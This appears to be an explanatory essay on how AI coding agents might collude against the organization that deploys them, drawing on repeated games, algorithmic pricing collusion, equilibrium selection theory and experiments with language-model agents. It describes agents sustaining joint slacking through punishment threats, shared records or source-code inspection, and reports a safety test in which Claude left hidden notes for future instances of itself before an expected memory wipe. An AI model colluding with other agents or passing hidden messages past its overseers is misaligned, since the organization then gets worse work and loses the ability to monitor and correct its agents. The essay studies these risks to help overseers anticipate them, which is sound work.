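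Threats also weaken when agents can't see what their colleagues did. Suppose the bonus is 25 and the agents can learn of a careful round only from a shared log, which shows it to both of them one time in ten. An agent that breaks the pattern still gains 0.25 but now has only a 10 percent chance of triggering the punishment, so the discount factor needed to sustain slacking rises from 0.2 to about 0.71.

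Both the cooperation an organization wants and the collusion it doesn't want are harder to sustain as groups grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, study groups in which each member's results contain some random noise. They measure how much information the group receives in each round about its members' individual results, divided by the number of members. If this amount is much smaller than 1 − δ, where δ is the weight members give to the next round relative to the current one, members do roughly what would be best for them in a single round.

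Large groups can sustain collusion by watching individuals and punishing only those who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which searches offenders' sugar shacks and impounds their syrup rather than threatening a price war. Punishing everyone works much less well in large groups, because 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, must shrink almost exponentially as the number of members grows. A hundred coding agents that see only whether the final release works would probably find it hard to sustain joint slacking by threats alone. It may be much easier if they can read records of one another's work, but they would need the same records to hold each other to careful work.

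Unequal patience can also break an arrangement. At a bonus of 25, an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 will take the immediate gain from careful work, even if its colleague's discount factor is 0.9. In the extreme case, a permanent agent works with a new colleague every round, and each colleague cares only about that round. The colleagues are always careful, so the permanent agent does best to be careful too.

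### Patience and memory in an AI worker

An organization can partly set an AI worker's patience through the objective it writes. An agent that follows a prompt to maximize its score on the current ticket has a discount factor of 0, and the incentive-only prediction at a bonus of 25 is careful work. If the objective is instead the agent's total score over a long project, its discount factor may be close to 1.

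AI workers' rounds can also be very short, so an agent with ordinary patience discounts very little from one round to the next. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly discount factor of around 10⁻⁷⁷. Conversely, an agent that finishes a module every half hour and gives next year's score half the weight of this year's has a discount factor of about 0.99996 per round. By the threshold above, the organization would need a bonus of more than 500,000 to rule out joint slacking by such agents.

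Many agents start each task without any memory of earlier ones, so they can't recall what their colleagues did. But the rule that supports joint slacking only requires an agent to know whether either agent has ever been careful. The agents could find this in the history of a shared codebase, or one could write it down for the next. Hadfield and Koh recount a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. An organization that resets its agents but keeps their files may still leave them the information this rule requires.

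If an agent is replaced with a copy that reads the same history, the copy might continue the same pattern, so the pattern could outlast every agent that took part in it. But the outgoing agent has a reason to maintain the pattern in its last round only if it cares about the copy's score. If it cares only about its own, it should deviate in that round whenever it gains by doing so, because the punishment will fall on its successor. The organization therefore has to specify whose future scores count before anyone can predict the agents' behavior from their incentives.

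Some agents might not need repeated dealings to collude. Hadfield and Koh describe program equilibrium, in which programs choose their actions after reading each other's source code. Suppose each coding agent is a program that does cursory work if the other program is identical to it and careful work otherwise. At a bonus of 25, two such programs would both do cursory work and get 2.5 each, even in a single round. If one were replaced with a different program, the remaining one would work carefully, and the replacement could get at most 1.5. Language-model agents can't usually inspect each other this completely, although they may know that they share a model and a prompt.

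### High prices with and without threats

The folk theorem shows that threats could support a collusive-looking outcome, one that benefits the agents jointly at the expense of the organization or its customers. Agents who reach such an outcome aren't necessarily using threats. Economists have examined this question most closely in simulated markets, where two algorithms repeatedly set prices and both profit if prices stay high.

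In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates the table as it goes. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

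*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs of algorithms but reached a different conclusion. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged about 0.67. With learning switched off, undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as the punishment explanation predicts. But when one algorithm was forced to raise its price instead, its partner usually still responded with a price cut. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

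A punishment rule could respond to price increases too, so a better test is whether the algorithms had a more profitable strategy available. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each algorithm's best long-run response to its partner and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one pair, at least one algorithm could have gained by changing its strategy. Those pairs were not in equilibrium, so the folk theorem can't explain their prices. The algorithms kept prices high because they stopped experimenting before they found the more profitable strategies.

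The algorithms also did not have a general strategy for colluding. When the researchers paired algorithms that had trained with different partners, the average on the price scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When they tested the algorithms against a partner that would keep prices high until undercut and then punish forever, 77 percent undercut it within four periods.

Other learning methods may produce real threats of punishment more often. Frick studied newer algorithms that can reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, versus roughly a million for Q-learning. In 36 percent of simulations, they learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable, and in the rest, the gains from deviating were usually tiny. This supports the punishment explanation, but most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs also passed a one-period test even though a more profitable long-run strategy was available.

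Prices can rise even if firms don't care about the future. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, model two firms that maximize only their current profits, don't communicate, and can't carry out complicated punishments. Each firm uses past prices to estimate how its rival responds to its own price. The rival doesn't respond within the period, but random shocks sometimes push both prices in the same direction. Each firm then starts to believe that its rival follows its price changes, so both raise their prices, which seems to confirm the belief.

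To see why this belief matters, suppose a firm sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* units when it charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, and production costs nothing. If each firm takes the other's price as fixed, both end up charging about 3.33. If each believes the other will match any price it sets, it expects to sell 10 − *p* units and charges 5, the price a cartel would choose. In Cho and Williams's model, independent shocks eventually break the apparent link between the firms' prices, and prices fall back to the competitive level. An observer could easily mistake this fall for a price war that punishes a cheater.

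The two coding agents could make a similar choice. At a bonus of 25, an agent that expects its colleague to do whatever it does will slack, because it expects 2.5 from cursory work and 1.5 from careful work. A 74 percent chance of a match is enough for it to slack. The expectation of a match could well be accurate for two copies of one model with the same prompt, even though neither copy's choice causes the other's.

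Learning can also link the behavior of agents that remember nothing about earlier rounds. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof by the economists Banchio and Mantegazza about two Q-learning algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, the algorithms alternate between phases of cooperation and defection when they experiment randomly a moderate amount. Their estimates of each action's value become correlated because they learn from the same joint outcomes, and this correlation supports cooperation in place of the threat used in the folk theorem.

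Some high prices are equilibria even without explicit threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports on a proof by the computer scientist Aaron Roth and four colleagues. One seller uses an algorithm designed so that no single fixed price would have done much better in hindsight. The other seller then looks for a profitable pricing strategy against it. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level, and some such pairs of strategies are equilibria. Banning algorithms that make threats would therefore not guarantee competitive prices.

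It is unclear how much of this applies to real markets. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same time. Competing firms would probably need an explicit agreement to do that. The objection is weaker for AI workers, because a single organization creates similar conditions when it launches several copies of one model with the same instructions. But language-model agents usually don't update their parameters on the job, so they would have to learn to collude in joint training or through the notes they keep. Language models have reached high prices in simulated markets, and they can reason about threats they have read about as well as learn from their own profits.

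## Theories of which equilibrium gets played

At a bonus of 15, joint careful work and joint cursory work are both equilibria for the two coding agents, and there are many more if the agents work together repeatedly. Economists use the term "equilibrium selection" for whatever determines which equilibrium the players reach. Some theories would let an overseer predict the outcome from the payoffs alone. Others also require the overseer to know how the agents learn, what they have seen their colleagues do, or how their prompt describes the choice.

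### The most rewarding equilibrium and the safest one

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a single rational solution for every game. They compared equilibria mainly by payoff dominance and risk dominance.

A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium. In the two-agent bonus example, each agent gets 0.1*b* if both work cursorily and 0.1*b* − 1 if both work carefully. Joint cursory work is therefore payoff-dominant at every bonus from 10 to 20, the range in which both are equilibria.

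Risk dominance takes account of what an agent loses if it misjudges its colleague. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best when the other player is equally likely to do either. Let *p* again be the probability an agent assigns to its colleague being careful. Careful work is worth *p*(0.1*b* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(0.15*b* − 1), and cursory work is worth (1 − *p*)(0.1*b*). Careful work is at least as good when

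*p* ≥ 20/*b* − 1.

This threshold falls from 1 at a bonus of 10 to 0 at a bonus of 20, and it passes one half at a bonus of about 13.3. Risk dominance therefore selects cursory work below that bonus and careful work above it.

At a bonus of 15, the two criteria select different equilibria. Both agents would rather slack together, but slacking is riskier. A cursory agent gets 0 if its colleague is careful, while a careful agent gets at least 0.5 whatever its colleague does. For two-by-two games, Harsanyi and Selten calculate what each player would lose if that player alone deviated from an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each agent would lose 0.5 by deviating from joint careful work and 0.25 by deviating from joint cursory work, so the products are 0.25 and 0.0625, and joint careful work is risk-dominant.

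The same calculation for the team bonus and for the individual bonus with rescues gives a different pattern.

| Scheme | Bonuses with two such equilibria | Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Careful work becomes risk-dominant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for passing when the colleague fails | 10 to 20 | cursory | 13.3 |
| Team bonus | 6.25 to 8.3 | careful | 7.1 |
| Individual bonus with rescue of joint failures | 6.25 to 8.3 | cursory | 7.1 |

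Risk dominance selects the same equilibrium under the team bonus and the rescue because it depends only on what an agent gains by changing its own action. Payoff dominance also depends on how a colleague's slacking affects the agent, and that slacking hurts the agent under the team bonus but protects it under the rescue. With a team bonus of 7, an organization gets careful work if its agents aim for the equilibrium they like best and cursory work if they play safe. In the two-agent example with a bonus of 15, it gets cursory work if they aim for the equilibrium they like best and careful work if they play safe.

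Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Their procedure discards any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium, then compares the risks of those that remain. In the two-agent bonus example, only joint cursory work remains at every bonus between 10 and 20, so the procedure selects it without comparing risks. Two agents that cared only about their own scores and had never communicated would both do cursory work if they reasoned this way.

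An agent benefits from aiming for the best equilibrium only if it is confident that its colleague will too, which is a problem for payoff dominance. At a bonus of 15, the agent has to be more than two thirds sure that its colleague will slack. Defenders of payoff dominance usually reply that rational players can all see which equilibrium is best for everyone, so they have good reason to trust each other to choose it. Harsanyi himself gave up this position in 1995 in favor of risk dominance.

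Risk dominance is also open to question, because even odds are a natural guess for an agent that knows nothing about its colleague, but an agent in an organization usually knows something. Economists have tried to answer this objection by deriving the same criterion from other assumptions about what players know or how they learn.

### Small doubts about the bonus

So far, both agents have known the exact bonus, and each has known that the other knows it. According to van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), one of the two equilibria can disappear without this shared certainty. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error of its own.

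Suppose the prompt does not state the bonus, and each coding agent estimates it from its own past scores. The estimates are very accurate, but their errors are independent. An agent that estimates the bonus at less than 10 will do cursory work whatever it expects its colleague to do.

Now consider an agent whose estimate is just above 10. Its colleague's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so the chance that the colleague's estimate is below 10, and that the colleague will therefore certainly be cursory, is nearly one half. With a bonus this close to 10, careful work is worthwhile only if the colleague is almost certain to be careful, so the agent will be cursory too.

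Both agents can work this out, so each knows that a colleague with an estimate slightly above 10 will also slack. That makes slacking the best choice at a slightly higher estimate too. Repeating this reasoning raises the threshold for careful work to 13.3, where a 50% chance that the colleague is careful is enough to make careful work worthwhile. Similar reasoning starts at 20, above which careful work is always best, and lowers the threshold to 13.3. Each agent therefore has only one reasonable strategy, to be careful if its estimate is above 13.3 and slack if it is below. If the true bonus is 15, both agents will be careful.

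Careful work becomes risk-dominant at this cutoff. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that the cutoff and the point of risk dominance coincide in two-by-two games generally as the errors shrink toward zero.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents an example from Carlsson and van Damme in which two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. If each player observes θ with a small error, each invests only when its observation is above one half, and this cutoff stays the same however small the errors are.

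Morris and Shin attribute the usual multiplicity of equilibria to two simplifying assumptions. One is that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The other is that players in equilibrium are certain what the others will do. Without these assumptions, players can't coordinate their expectations so perfectly.

The result extends to large groups in which all members have the same payoffs and their actions are strategic complements. Each member does whatever would be best if the proportion of others taking a given action were equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Under that belief, half of the others are careful on average, so a coding agent compared with a randomly chosen member of a large team would again be careful at bonuses above 13.3.

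An organization can restore both equilibria by announcing the bonus. If both agents read in a shared prompt that the bonus is 15, they no longer have private estimates of it. Morris and Shin point out that public information can have a surprisingly large effect when people want to coordinate, because they also learn from it what others have heard. They suggest that this may be why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say something obvious.

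A defender of the theory could reply that the agents may still have private doubts about something else, such as how much compute the other agent would need to work carefully. That is plausible for two people, but two copies of one model that read the same prompt and files might well make identical estimates, with the same errors.

The theory is also less definite outside two-by-two games. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended it to games with strategic complements and any number of players and actions. They found that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. They also gave conditions on the payoffs under which the distribution doesn't matter.

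### Learning with rare mistakes

Agents could also reach an equilibrium just by responding to what they have seen others do. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) model populations whose members usually choose the best response to recent behavior but occasionally do something else.

In one example, a team of five coding agents has a bonus of 15, and the organization compares each agent with all four others. In every round, each agent chooses the action that would have done best against the others' actions in the previous round. Each agent does the opposite by mistake one time in a hundred.

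If the agents never made mistakes, the team would always keep doing the kind of work it started with, careful or cursory. With mistakes, it sometimes switches. Careful work is best for an agent when more than a third of its colleagues are careful, so two simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch a cursory team to careful work, while switching a careful team to cursory work takes four. With these error rates, two or more mistakes occur about once in 1,000 rounds, and four or more about once in 20 million. Over a long enough period, the team will therefore do careful work nearly all the time.

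As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends in the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 1, even if everyone would prefer the other equilibrium.

But leaving joint cursory work may take a very long time. If each round lasts half an hour, the team of five will need about three weeks on average. A team of 30 would need ten simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in four trillion rounds, or less than once every 200 million years. For a team of that size, the theory's long-run prediction is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on how the agents behaved at the start.

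The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that a large team can change faster if each agent deals with only a few colleagues. Suppose the 30 agents form a ring, and the organization compares each one only with its two neighbors. An agent then does best by working carefully if at least one neighbor does. If two adjacent agents both work carefully by mistake, which happens about once a week, careful work can spread from them around the whole ring.

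The prediction also depends on how the agents revise their choices. If they copy whoever did best instead of working out a best response, a population can end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium, as Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996. The waiting times above apply only if the agents make mistakes independently. A change to a shared prompt might cause 30 copies of one model to make the same mistake at once, and the team could quickly switch equilibria.

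Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, raise a more basic objection to the standard result, which assumes that mistakes are about equally common in every situation. Many economists interpret these mistakes as experiments, and people presumably experiment less when they are doing well.

Each coding agent gets 1.5 when all are cursory and only 0.5 when all are careful, so the agents have less reason to experiment while they are cursory. Suppose the team of five makes mistakes one time in 100 while it is careful but one time in 100,000 while it is cursory. The team will now take about a billion rounds to leave joint cursory work and only about 20 million to return to it, so it will be cursory most of the time.

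Bergin and Lipman prove that a suitable choice of mistake rates can produce any outcome that could last without mistakes. The original prediction is therefore precise only because of an assumption about the mistakes.

The original prediction can survive some variation in mistake rates. Bergin and Lipman note that it is essentially unchanged if mistakes in one situation are always, say, ten times as common as in another while both rates shrink toward zero. In a large team of coding agents, the result would reverse only if the mistake rate during joint slacking were less than roughly the square of the rate during careful work. Whether real agents' mistake rates differ that much depends on how they explore, and can't be determined from the payoffs.

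### Focal points and precedents

People can often coordinate even when the payoffs don't favor one equilibrium over another. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked just as well if both had chosen it, but the terminal was a focal point, an equilibrium that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. Schelling also asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, with the rule that two partners would get nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six of them claimed $50.

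Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden repeated this kind of test with real payments in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). When asked simply to name a year, many people gave the year they were born. When people could earn money by matching a stranger's answer, most chose 1990, the year of the experiment. They tried to predict what would stand out to someone else rather than just saying the first thing that came to mind.

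In the two-agent bonus example, a prompt could make careful work stand out by describing it as the normal procedure, or cursory work by printing the payoff table, in which the total is highest when both agents work cursorily and get 1.5 each. Neither prompt would change the incentives, but either might change what each agent expects of the other. A precedent can have the same effect. If the project's history shows that the last two agents skipped their tests, new agents may each expect the other to skip them too.

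Schelling's idea is easy to apply after the fact, when almost any outcome can seem to have stood out. Researchers also still disagree about how focal points form. One approach is to measure separately which options stand out, for example by asking other players to guess the most common choice. Another is to model how players predict one another.

The cognitive hierarchy model takes this second approach. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for predicting human choices. In the model, some players choose at random, and everyone else chooses the best response to a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. With a parameter value that often fits experimental data, about 22 percent of players choose at random. In the two-agent bonus example, the model then predicts that 89 percent of agents will be careful if the bonus is just above 13.3, but only 11 percent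 if it is just below.

The model thus also predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium, but only because its simplest players choose at random. If they chose whatever stood out, the other players might choose it too. At a bonus of 15, an agent that expected the simplest players to be cursory would be cursory too, and so would an agent that expected others to respond this way.

### What should "we" do?

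Best-response reasoning sometimes can't justify even an obvious choice. Suppose two players each say "high" or "low", and each gets 10 if both say "high", 1 if both say "low", and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone would say "high". But a player should say it only if the other player will, and the other player is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people escape the circle by reasoning as a team. Team reasoners ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", find the combination of actions that is best for the group, and do their part in it. In the game above, the best combination is for both to say "high".

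At a bonus of 15, team reasoning would lead the two coding agents to be cursory, because together they get 3 if both are cursory, 1 if both are careful, and 1.25 if they choose differently. But this assumes that each agent takes "we" to mean the two of them. If each thought of itself as part of the whole organization, it would also count the harm from worse software and might conclude that both should be careful. An organization could influence which group the agents identify with by how it describes the team in the prompt.

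Team reasoning may do more than select an equilibrium, which makes behavior harder to predict from individual incentives. At a bonus of 25, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, agents that reasoned as a team would slack together even in a single round, although that isn't an equilibrium. They would be maximizing the pair's total score instead of their individual scores, which looks very much like having a goal of their own.

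A defender could reply that people think as a group only in some situations, for example when they can see that they need each other to get a good result. This makes the theory more believable, but the overseer then needs another theory of when agents will start to think as a group.

### What people do in experiments

Payoff dominance has predicted behavior poorly in the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group chooses an effort level, gives up some payoff for each unit of effort, and receives a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group. An assembly line that moves only as fast as its slowest worker is similar. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone is better off in equilibria with higher effort, so payoff dominance selects the highest level.

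Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported the first experiments with this game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They found that groups commonly failed to reach the best equilibrium.

A simple calculation suggests why this is hard for a large group. If each of 16 people independently has a 90 percent chance of choosing the highest effort, the chance that one person's 15 colleagues all do so is only 21 percent, compared with 90 percent for the one colleague in a pair. Even someone who is optimistic about each colleague may therefore decide that high effort isn't worthwhile.

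Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that uncertainty about other people's choices drove these experimental results, and that the traditional ways of narrowing down equilibria don't explain them. Crawford instead explains them by how players adapt as they repeat the game. Other economists think coordination failure is the exception, both in and outside the laboratory.

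Stag hunts, like the one the team bonus creates, test risk dominance directly. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People chose the cooperative action more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient. In many experiments, people began by trying for the better equilibrium and moved toward the risk-dominant one as they repeated the game, so the criterion that fits best may depend on whether researchers look at early or late rounds.

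In a larger experiment, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, 2025) had over 600 people play a two-player game modeled on situations such as two software developers building shared tools. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay for an investment that would permanently raise the payoff from teamwork. They then chose between a team task, which paid well only if both chose it, and a safer individual task.

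Suppose the individual task yields 4, a successful team task yields 6, and choosing the team task alone yields nothing. A player should choose the team task if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other player will too. If investment raises the successful payoff to 10, a 40 percent chance is enough. Investment therefore makes the team task less risky as well as more rewarding, although it is wasted if the pair fails to cooperate.

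Most pairs in the experiment coordinated on the team task but invested too little. The baseline rate of full efficiency was 43 percent. In one efficient equilibrium, players would punish each other for failing to invest, but actual behavior was closer to an equilibrium in which players cooperated on the task and ignored how their investments benefited their partner.

The players' characteristics mattered too. Gill and colleagues had measured in advance how well each person read other people's mental states and how often they chose the cooperative action in seven separate stag hunts. A pair whose average score for reading mental states was one standard deviation higher was about five percentage points more likely to reach full efficiency. The same difference in cooperation went with an increase of about seven points. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning were much less predictive.

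Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found a similar link in indefinitely repeated games, where people who had taken the risky cooperative action in a stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate. They suggest that people who are less affected by uncertainty about others are more willing to try to build cooperation. Two groups with the same incentives could therefore reach different equilibria because their members handle that uncertainty differently.

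### Can payoffs settle the question?

The game theorist Roger Myerson doubted that any formula based on payoffs could predict which equilibrium people will play. Anything that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them all to expect it, and they then play it because they expect the others to. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula 2012) quotes Myerson as writing that which equilibrium gets played depends on "the psychology of human perception and the cultural background of the players".

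De Paula therefore warns that estimates of how often people choose each equilibrium, based on past data, may no longer apply after a new policy, because the policy may change what people pay attention to. An organization could run into this problem by rewriting its agents' prompt, even if it left the bonus unchanged.

De Paula notes that many economists are less pessimistic and argue that some equilibria are more likely than others, such as those that are risk-dominant or that can't be improved for everyone at once. In research on how couples make decisions, for example, several important papers support the view that a husband and wife will not settle on an outcome when another would be better for both. This assumption is reasonable for two people who know each other well and can talk, but less so for two coding agents that choose without seeing each other's decisions.

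Manning and Horton's study gives some idea of how often the choice between criteria matters. They sampled 1,500 games from a family of 883,320, most of which nobody is likely to have played. In each game, two players each choose a number, usually receive points for it, and may earn a bonus that depends on both numbers. They used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to choose one symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy.

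The procedure gave an answer for 1,487 games. Of these, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, so there was nothing to select. The other 1,020 games, or 69 percent, had more than one, and one game had 10,051.

For the games with several equilibria, Manning and Horton report that the procedure selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. The counts may overlap because an equilibrium can meet both criteria, but they can't both refer to the same 1,020 games, since 1,026 exceeds that total. Still, selection seems to have followed payoff dominance in only about a third of the games and risk dominance in most of the others. The proportions might be quite different in real workplaces, because the researchers designed the games to be varied rather than typical.

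Then 4,249 people each played one of the games once. About 30 percent chose the number that was most likely under the selected equilibrium, slightly more than the 28.5 percent who chose the number that was most likely under the cognitive hierarchy model. But 54 percent chose a number that had zero probability under the selected equilibrium.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the equilibrium predictions to assume that people choose at random 20 percent of the time. By the study's figures, the adjusted predictions still fit people's choices slightly worse than assigning every number the same probability. People might get closer to the selected equilibrium with practice, but payoffs poorly predicted their first attempt at an unfamiliar game.

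### What an overseer needs to know besides the incentives

The theories make different predictions for the two coding agents at a bonus of 15, and each prediction depends on facts that aren't in the payoff table.

| Theory | Prediction at *b* = 15 | What it requires besides the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | cursory | confidence that the other agent will also aim for the best equilibrium |
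| Risk dominance | careful | no better guess about the other agent than even odds |
| Global games | careful | private doubts about the payoffs that differ between the agents |
| Learning with rare mistakes | careful, eventually | the team's starting point, its way of learning, its mistake rates and the time available |
| Focal points and precedent | either | the wording of the prompt, the project's history and what the agents expect each other to notice |
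| Team reasoning | cursory, if "we" means the two agents | the group each agent has in mind and when it reasons as a member |

An organization can find out some of these things more easily for AI workers than for people. It has their prompts and the project's history, and it can run the same team many times from the same starting point. It may find it harder to learn what the agents expect of each other, especially if those expectations come from training.

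All of these theories except team reasoning are ways to work out *p*, the probability that an agent assigns to its colleague being careful. If an overseer could measure *p* directly, it wouldn't need to choose between them.

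## Which equilibria language-model agents reach in experiments

Researchers can put language-model agents in the same game many times and count the outcomes, though they usually can't observe what each agent expects the others to do. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran 20 markets in which four copies of a DeepSeek model competed on price. The copies had the same prompt and incentives every time, and they couldn't communicate. Half of the markets ended near the competitive price, which is what the sellers would charge in equilibrium if they met only once. In the other half, prices settled well above it.

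Some of this variation is due to chance, because language models generate text partly at random. But agents can also consistently reach one outcome more often than others, for reasons that have little to do with the payoffs.

### Where a leaning comes from

Copies of a single model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tend to make the same choice when given the same prompt. So in the two-agent bonus example, two copies will usually both be careful or both be cursory, even if neither thinks about the other. Which of these happens depends on what the model learned in training and what it reads on the job.

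Models learn conventions from their training text, such as going out on Saturday night, along with textbook accounts of price wars and the prisoner's dilemma. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or rewards, which can make it more or less likely to cooperate.

The wording of the prompt can have a large effect too. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each copy of a small Llama model a Myers-Briggs personality type and had the copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76 percent of the time and agents with "thinking" types 22 percent, although they all faced the same payoffs. An organization might create a similar difference by accident if it describes one agent as a relentless optimizer and another as a supportive teammate.

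Even the order in which a prompt lists the options can affect a model's choice. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the payoffs gave no reason to favor either action, and all six models nearly always chose the action listed first when playing the role that wins by matching. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 trials, and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. When the models could reason before answering, order mattered mainly when the payoffs left them indifferent. Two coding agents with little reason to prefer either careful or cursory work might therefore settle on the option their prompt listed first.

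Foster also asked the models to randomize between two actions with stated probabilities, and none could do this reliably without a random number generator. So language-model agents probably won't play the mixed equilibrium of the two-agent bonus example without one.

The history in an agent's context can also set a precedent. In several of Lee's markets, the price the agents happened to post in the first round lasted until the end.

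Agents from different developers may favor different equilibria even if the developers gave them the same aim. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) imagines two teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly toward one another. Each population may settle into an equilibrium that maximizes some reasonable measure of everyone's welfare. The two populations can still do badly when they interact if they have settled into different equilibria.

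Suppose one developer's coding agents have learned to be careful with each other, and another's have learned to be cursory. Each population splits its payoffs equally, so both developers could call their agents fair. If an organization pairs one agent from each population and the bonus is 15, the careful agent gets 1.25 and the cursory agent gets nothing, and either would gain by switching to match the other. Clifton suggests that developers coordinate before they deploy their agents, at least on how the agents will settle high-stakes disputes.

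### Matching without communication

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests how well agents choose the same answer when they can't communicate. More than 20 models answered 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, both players earn the same amount if they choose the same time from Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Every matching pair of answers is an equilibrium with the same payoff, so the payoffs give players no reason to prefer one.

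The study scores each group by its coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of the *n* members gave answer *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all answers, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten agents answer the question above, and six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Sunday night. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one agent and then another. Both agents chose Saturday night in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws and Friday lunchtime in 3 × 2 = 6, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4. The researchers multiply this by the number of options, five, to get a score of 2. Agents that answered at random would score about 1, and agents in complete agreement would score 5.

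When told only to pick an option, people followed their own tastes and seldom matched, while the models matched much more often. People improved a great deal once they had a reason to match. On the Amsterdam questions, their score rose from 1.12 to 1.85, while the score for a group of Llama models rose from 2.02 to 2.24.

On the Nottingham questions, people trying to coordinate did clearly better than a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. The largest gaps came from questions where one answer stood out to people for reasons the models missed. Most people chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When the options were four American states and Ontario, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number listed, which few people would notice.

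Groups from a single model family coordinated better than mixed groups, mainly because their answers varied less. It is unclear whether they did as well as people in Nottingham. The study's text says that people still did better, but one of its tables gives coordination scores of 2.50 for the Llama group, 2.14 for the Qwen group and 2.18 for people. A pool of people and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions than people alone.

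Longer reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models either. Their scores stayed about the same or fell, and their explanations grew more elaborate but often ended with an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Reasoning may not have helped because all the equilibria have the same payoff, which leaves little basis for choosing one. A short instruction to choose like someone from Nottingham helped more, and brought the mixed group up to the human score or above it.

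The study also included a game in which the players prefer different equilibria. Two players each decide, without talking, which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Any division that both players choose is an equilibrium, so a board with five discs has 32 equilibria. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player. Pairs of people earned a combined total of about 51 points, while pairs made up of a person and the model earned about 61.

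### The safe choice and the rewarding one

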